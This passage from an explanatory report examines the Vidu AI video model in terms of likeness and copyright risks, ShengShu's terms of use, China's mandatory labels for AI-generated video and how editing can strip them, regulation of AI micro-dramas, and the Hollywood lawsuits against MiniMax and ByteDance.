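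Some of the new jobs may not last, because a better model needs fewer attempts, which leaves less work for the people who generate and sort clips all day. Qidian wants every employee to be able to make a drama alone, and project director Chen Jie told Sixth Tone that the studio has to work faster to stay profitable as prices keep falling.

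## Likeness, copyright and labelling

Anna and Lena are invented, so a studio can put them in a series without asking anyone's permission. This is not true of real people or of characters from other works. 爱范儿 ran its launch-day test of Q4 Preview under a headline about making Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic dance as a boy band to the pop song "APT." Its test scenes also borrowed from *Dune*, *King of Comedy* and two video games. A producer who wanted to sell clips like these would face several possible objections:

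| Clip | What it borrows | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Dance by Altman and Amodei | Two living people's faces, and the song if the clip includes it | Both men, the songwriters and the record company |
| *Dune* palace and sandworms | Designs, characters and a line of dialogue | The owners of the film and book rights |
| *King of Comedy* street scene | A famous exchange and its staging | The film's owners, and the actors if viewers can recognise them |
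| Temple fight | The heroes of *Black Myth: Wukong* and *Phantom Blade Zero* | The two game developers |

Copyright generally protects a particular film or design, not the idea behind it. Anyone can film the legend of the Monkey King, which comes from a sixteenth-century novel, but they can't copy the face and armour that the game's artists designed. A magazine's test may have a better legal defence than a commercial series, because many countries allow some use of copyrighted work for comment or parody.

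爱范儿's descriptions of the film and game scenes don't mention permission from the owners or any request that Vidu refused. Automatic checks may still have run and let the requests through. The Vidu website's privacy policy (Vidu, 2025) names two outside companies, NetEase and Shumei, that review users' content, but it doesn't specify which people or characters they block.

### What Vidu's terms cover

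ShengShu's *Terms of Use* (2025) apply to customers who use Vidu through the API. They took effect in January 2025, long before Q4 Preview, and make the customer responsible for almost everything. Customers promise they have all the rights and consents needed for the material they upload. If Anna's portrait showed a real actress, the studio would need her agreement before uploading it. The terms also forbid violating copyright, privacy and the right to one's likeness.

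Shengshu may block or delete any input or output without notice, but accepts no duty to monitor them. If someone makes a claim against Shengshu over a customer's clip, the customer has to cover Shengshu's losses and legal fees. Shengshu generally limits its own liability to a customer to what they paid in the previous twelve months, or a sum set by law if that is higher.

Voices raise the same problem as faces. On its technical page for models up to Q3, Vidu tells developers that they can "clone any voice", and the page's list of settings for a video request has no field for confirming the speaker's consent. A tick box would prove little, so Vidu could more safely have the speaker read out a new sentence and compare it with the uploaded recording.

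The API terms permit commercial use but don't say who owns the finished clips. They class both inputs and outputs as "User Content", which suggests that Shengshu doesn't own the clips, but the label doesn't transfer any rights. The terms also reserve Shengshu's rights in its services, including "audio-visual contents", without stating whether this covers generated video. The omission could matter to a producer selling a series to a streaming platform, who may have to prove ownership.

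The free website plan may bar commercial use and put a visible Vidu watermark on each clip, according to ClipJury (2026), an anonymous review site and therefore a weak source. ClipJury lists the cheapest plan that allows commercial use and removes the watermark at $8 a month, billed yearly. Under Vidu's *General Terms & Conditions*, contest entrants guarantee that they own or have licensed everything in their videos, so they carry the legal risk themselves.

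It is unclear whether Shengshu trains its models on user uploads, and the API terms have no clause on it. The website's privacy policy allows the company to collect facial data from uploaded photos and videos for "providing and improving the Services". Improvement could include training, but the policy's fuller description mentions only research, usage trends and performance. A studio whose contract with an actress forbids training on her face would need a written answer from Shengshu.

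Under Shengshu's *Privacy Policy* (2025) for API customers, the company may give the authorities a user's account details and content to meet its duty to report illegal information. The company stores personal data in Singapore.

### The visible label and the label in the file

China requires AI-generated clips to be labelled even if they violate nobody's rights. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other authorities, including the broadcasting regulator, issued the rules as *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Since 1 September 2025, the rules have required one label that viewers can see and another in the metadata stored with the file.

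The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory technical standard, specifies both. The visible label must combine "AI" or its Chinese equivalent with the word for "generated" or "synthesised". It must appear at the start of the video, at an edge or in a corner of the picture, and stay on screen for at least two seconds at normal playback speed. Its characters must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, which is 54 pixels on an upright phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels.

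The metadata label is a short text under the name "AIGC", for AI-generated content. One entry records whether the content is definitely (1), possibly (2) or suspected to be (3) AI-made. Other entries identify the company that generated the content, the platform that distributed it, and the number each gave it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI generated synthetic video content*, an official guide shows where to store this text in MP4, MOV and other video formats. The authorities also encourage but do not require a digital watermark, a hidden signal in the picture or sound.

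### How a clip can lose its labels

If a studio generates the café scene through a cloud service, edits it into an episode and uploads the result, the footage may never have had a visible label. Alibaba Cloud's *Vidu-文生视频API参考*, the guide to using Vidu Q2 and Q3 on its servers in mainland China, describes a watermark in the bottom right corner that reads "内容由AI生成", or "content generated by AI". The watermark is off by default.

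A provider may legally supply a clip without the visible label if the user asks for it, the user agreement explains the user's labelling duties, and the provider keeps records for at least six months. The rules do not specify whether leaving a default setting unchanged counts as asking. Providers still have to add the metadata label.

Customers can also change that label. Tencent Cloud's *SubmitImageToVideoViduJob* (2026), a guide for another service that offers Vidu, describes a field where they can enter their own metadata text. If they leave it empty, the service uses Vidu's text. A studio can enter its own reference numbers there, but it could also enter false information. The standard reserves space in the label for a digital signature, which can reveal later changes, but deleting the whole label also removes the signature.

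Editing can also remove labels. An editor who trims the first two seconds of the café clip may cut out the only visible label. Exporting the episode creates a new file, and the editing program may not copy the old metadata into it. The standard allows only one metadata label per file, with one entry for the generating company, so an episode made from thirty clips can't keep the thirty original labels.

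When the studio uploads the episode, the platform has to look for evidence of AI generation and inform viewers accordingly:

| What the platform finds | Notice beside the video |
|---|---|
| A metadata label identifying AI content | AI-generated |
| No metadata label, but a declaration by the uploader | Possibly AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected AI-generated |
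| None of these | No notice required |

The studio still has to declare the episode as AI-made, even if editing removed both labels. The rules forbid malicious deletion, forgery or concealment of labels, and Vidu's API terms also forbid customers from removing or covering the marks. But the platform has to rely on its own detection if a studio fails to declare a realistic episode without labels, or if a viewer records the episode from a screen and uploads the copy. A robust enough digital watermark could survive editing and screen recording, which is the main argument for using one even though it is optional.

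### China's rules on likenesses and AI dramas

Xinhua reports that drama producers also need explicit consent before using a person's face or voice in AI content, and that the rules require approval before production, technical screening, human review and traceable records.

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines for disputes over AI face-swapping and voice cloning. The Beijing lawyer Wu Xiaolin summed up the standard for short dramas as "identifiable equals infringement" (Chen, 2026, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes*). He said courts could now apply the personality rights in China's Civil Code directly, without relying on administrative documents. If he is right, giving a character a new name or hairstyle would not protect a producer when viewers still recognised the actress. An invented face also carries some risk, because a model may generate one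 that resembles a real performer by chance.

Some celebrities have licensed their faces. Joey Wong, a Taiwanese actress, has reportedly allowed AI productions to use her younger likeness. The culture researcher Zhang Peng told Li and Li that unrestricted permission raises questions about who controls the likeness and how revenue is shared, and could put more pressure on ordinary actors. A licence limited to one series and a fixed period, with a share of the income, would avoid some of these problems.

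The National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA) regulates the dramas themselves. Global Times' *China releases draft regulation on micro-drama development* (2026) describes a proposal from June that would sort them into three categories:

- Category One covers higher-budget dramas and sensitive themes such as politics, military affairs, religion and law enforcement.
- Category Two covers general themes with medium budgets.
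- Category Three covers general themes with low budgets.

Dramas in the first two categories would need approval from a provincial or higher authority before release. The platform would review Category Three dramas and give each one an identification code. Many series made with a cheap model like Q4 Preview would probably fall into Category Three, but a low budget alone would not qualify them. *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, for example, might count as a military drama because it features modern soldiers.

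The regulator's demands grew stricter in the autumn. *China strengthens oversight as AI fuels micro-drama boom* (高, 2026) reports that NRTA official Wang Xiaoliang promised closer oversight at a press conference on 17 September, as AI raised new concerns about quality and rights. By early November, the NRTA was calling on platforms to have people review all content in full before release. It also promised tougher action against AI-assisted plagiarism, unauthorised remakes, and the use of faces and voices without permission, according to *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (Jiang, 2026).

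About 1,700 new AI titles appear each day. If each runs two hours, human reviewers would have to watch 3,400 hours of video daily to cover them all, which would take 425 people working eight hours each. Large platforms could afford that, but checking every face for a resemblance to a real person would take much longer.

In November the NRTA also began a two-month campaign against shoddy, vulgar and formulaic dramas. On 1 December it presented eight measures, including tighter control of videos uploaded by users, better content reviews and tougher penalties. People's Daily Online's *China to step up regulation on micro-dramas with vulgar, harmful content* (2026) describes the measures as a response to producers who put views ahead of quality.

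The rules will also affect which scripts are worth producing. *China tightens micro-drama oversight, targeting vulgar content and addictive viewing* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) reports that platforms must substantially reduce the share of dramas about domineering rich bosses, rebirth, revenge and time travel, and must not promote them through recommendations. A system like Qidian's, which writes outlines from whatever is already popular, could easily produce the stories that platforms now have to cut back. Xinhua's November report on the industry gives no figures for removed dramas or fines, so it is hard to judge how strictly the regulator enforces its rules.

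### The Hollywood studios against MiniMax and ByteDance

The largest court case over a Chinese video model concerns Hailuo AI, a service from Shanghai's MiniMax. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California on 16 September 2025, accusing it of "wilful and brazen" infringement. PetaPixel's *Disney and Universal Launch Copyright Lawsuit Against Popular Chinese AI Video Generator* (2025) reproduces a comparison from the complaint that places Hailuo's pictures of a flying armoured hero beside Disney's Iron Man. Kastner, Baxter and colleagues point out in *AI Back in Court* (2026) that MiniMax had advertised its product as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket".

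By December 2025 the studios had not formally delivered the lawsuit to the defendants, and the judge threatened to dismiss it because 90 days had passed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*, specialists had told the studios that delivery in Singapore and China could take eight to 24 months.

MiniMax and its affiliates then asked the court to reject the claims. Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al* reports that in April 2026 they called the case "entirely artificial". One of them, Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology, also disputed the court's jurisdiction over it.

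Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case on 22 May 2026. In his view, the studios "plausibly allege" widespread and intentional infringement, both direct and secondary, according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). A company infringes directly when it copies or displays protected work itself, and secondarily when it is responsible for infringement by its users. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) explains that the claims concern Hailuo's ability to generate near-perfect likenesses of famous characters. The ruling allows the suit to continue but doesn't decide whether MiniMax broke the law.

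ByteDance faced similar complaints in February 2026, after it released Seedance 2.0. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA called the model a "blatant infringement", and Disney sent a letter demanding that ByteDance stop letting users generate Disney characters, according to Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026). ByteDance promised stronger safeguards against unauthorised use "by users", wording that puts the responsibility on its customers. The Asia Society article, dated 18 February, mentions no lawsuit.

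Asia Society notes that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI also let users generate copyrighted characters when they first released their image and video models. This weakens the argument that Chinese developers are unusually careless, but it is not a defence in court. Asia Society also suggests that weak copyright enforcement in China may make it easier to collect training videos, but acknowledges that this doesn't show what any particular model was trained on.

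Shengshu is not a defendant in the MiniMax case, and the Seedance complaints were about ByteDance's model. But the studios' argument could apply to any service that generates famous characters on request. Warner Bros., one of the studios suing MiniMax, also distributed the recent *Dune* films that 爱范儿 imitated with Q4 Preview. If a studio sued Shengshu, Vidu's API terms would let the company try to recover its losses from the customer who made the clip. The terms would not prevent the lawsuit, because the studio never agreed to them.
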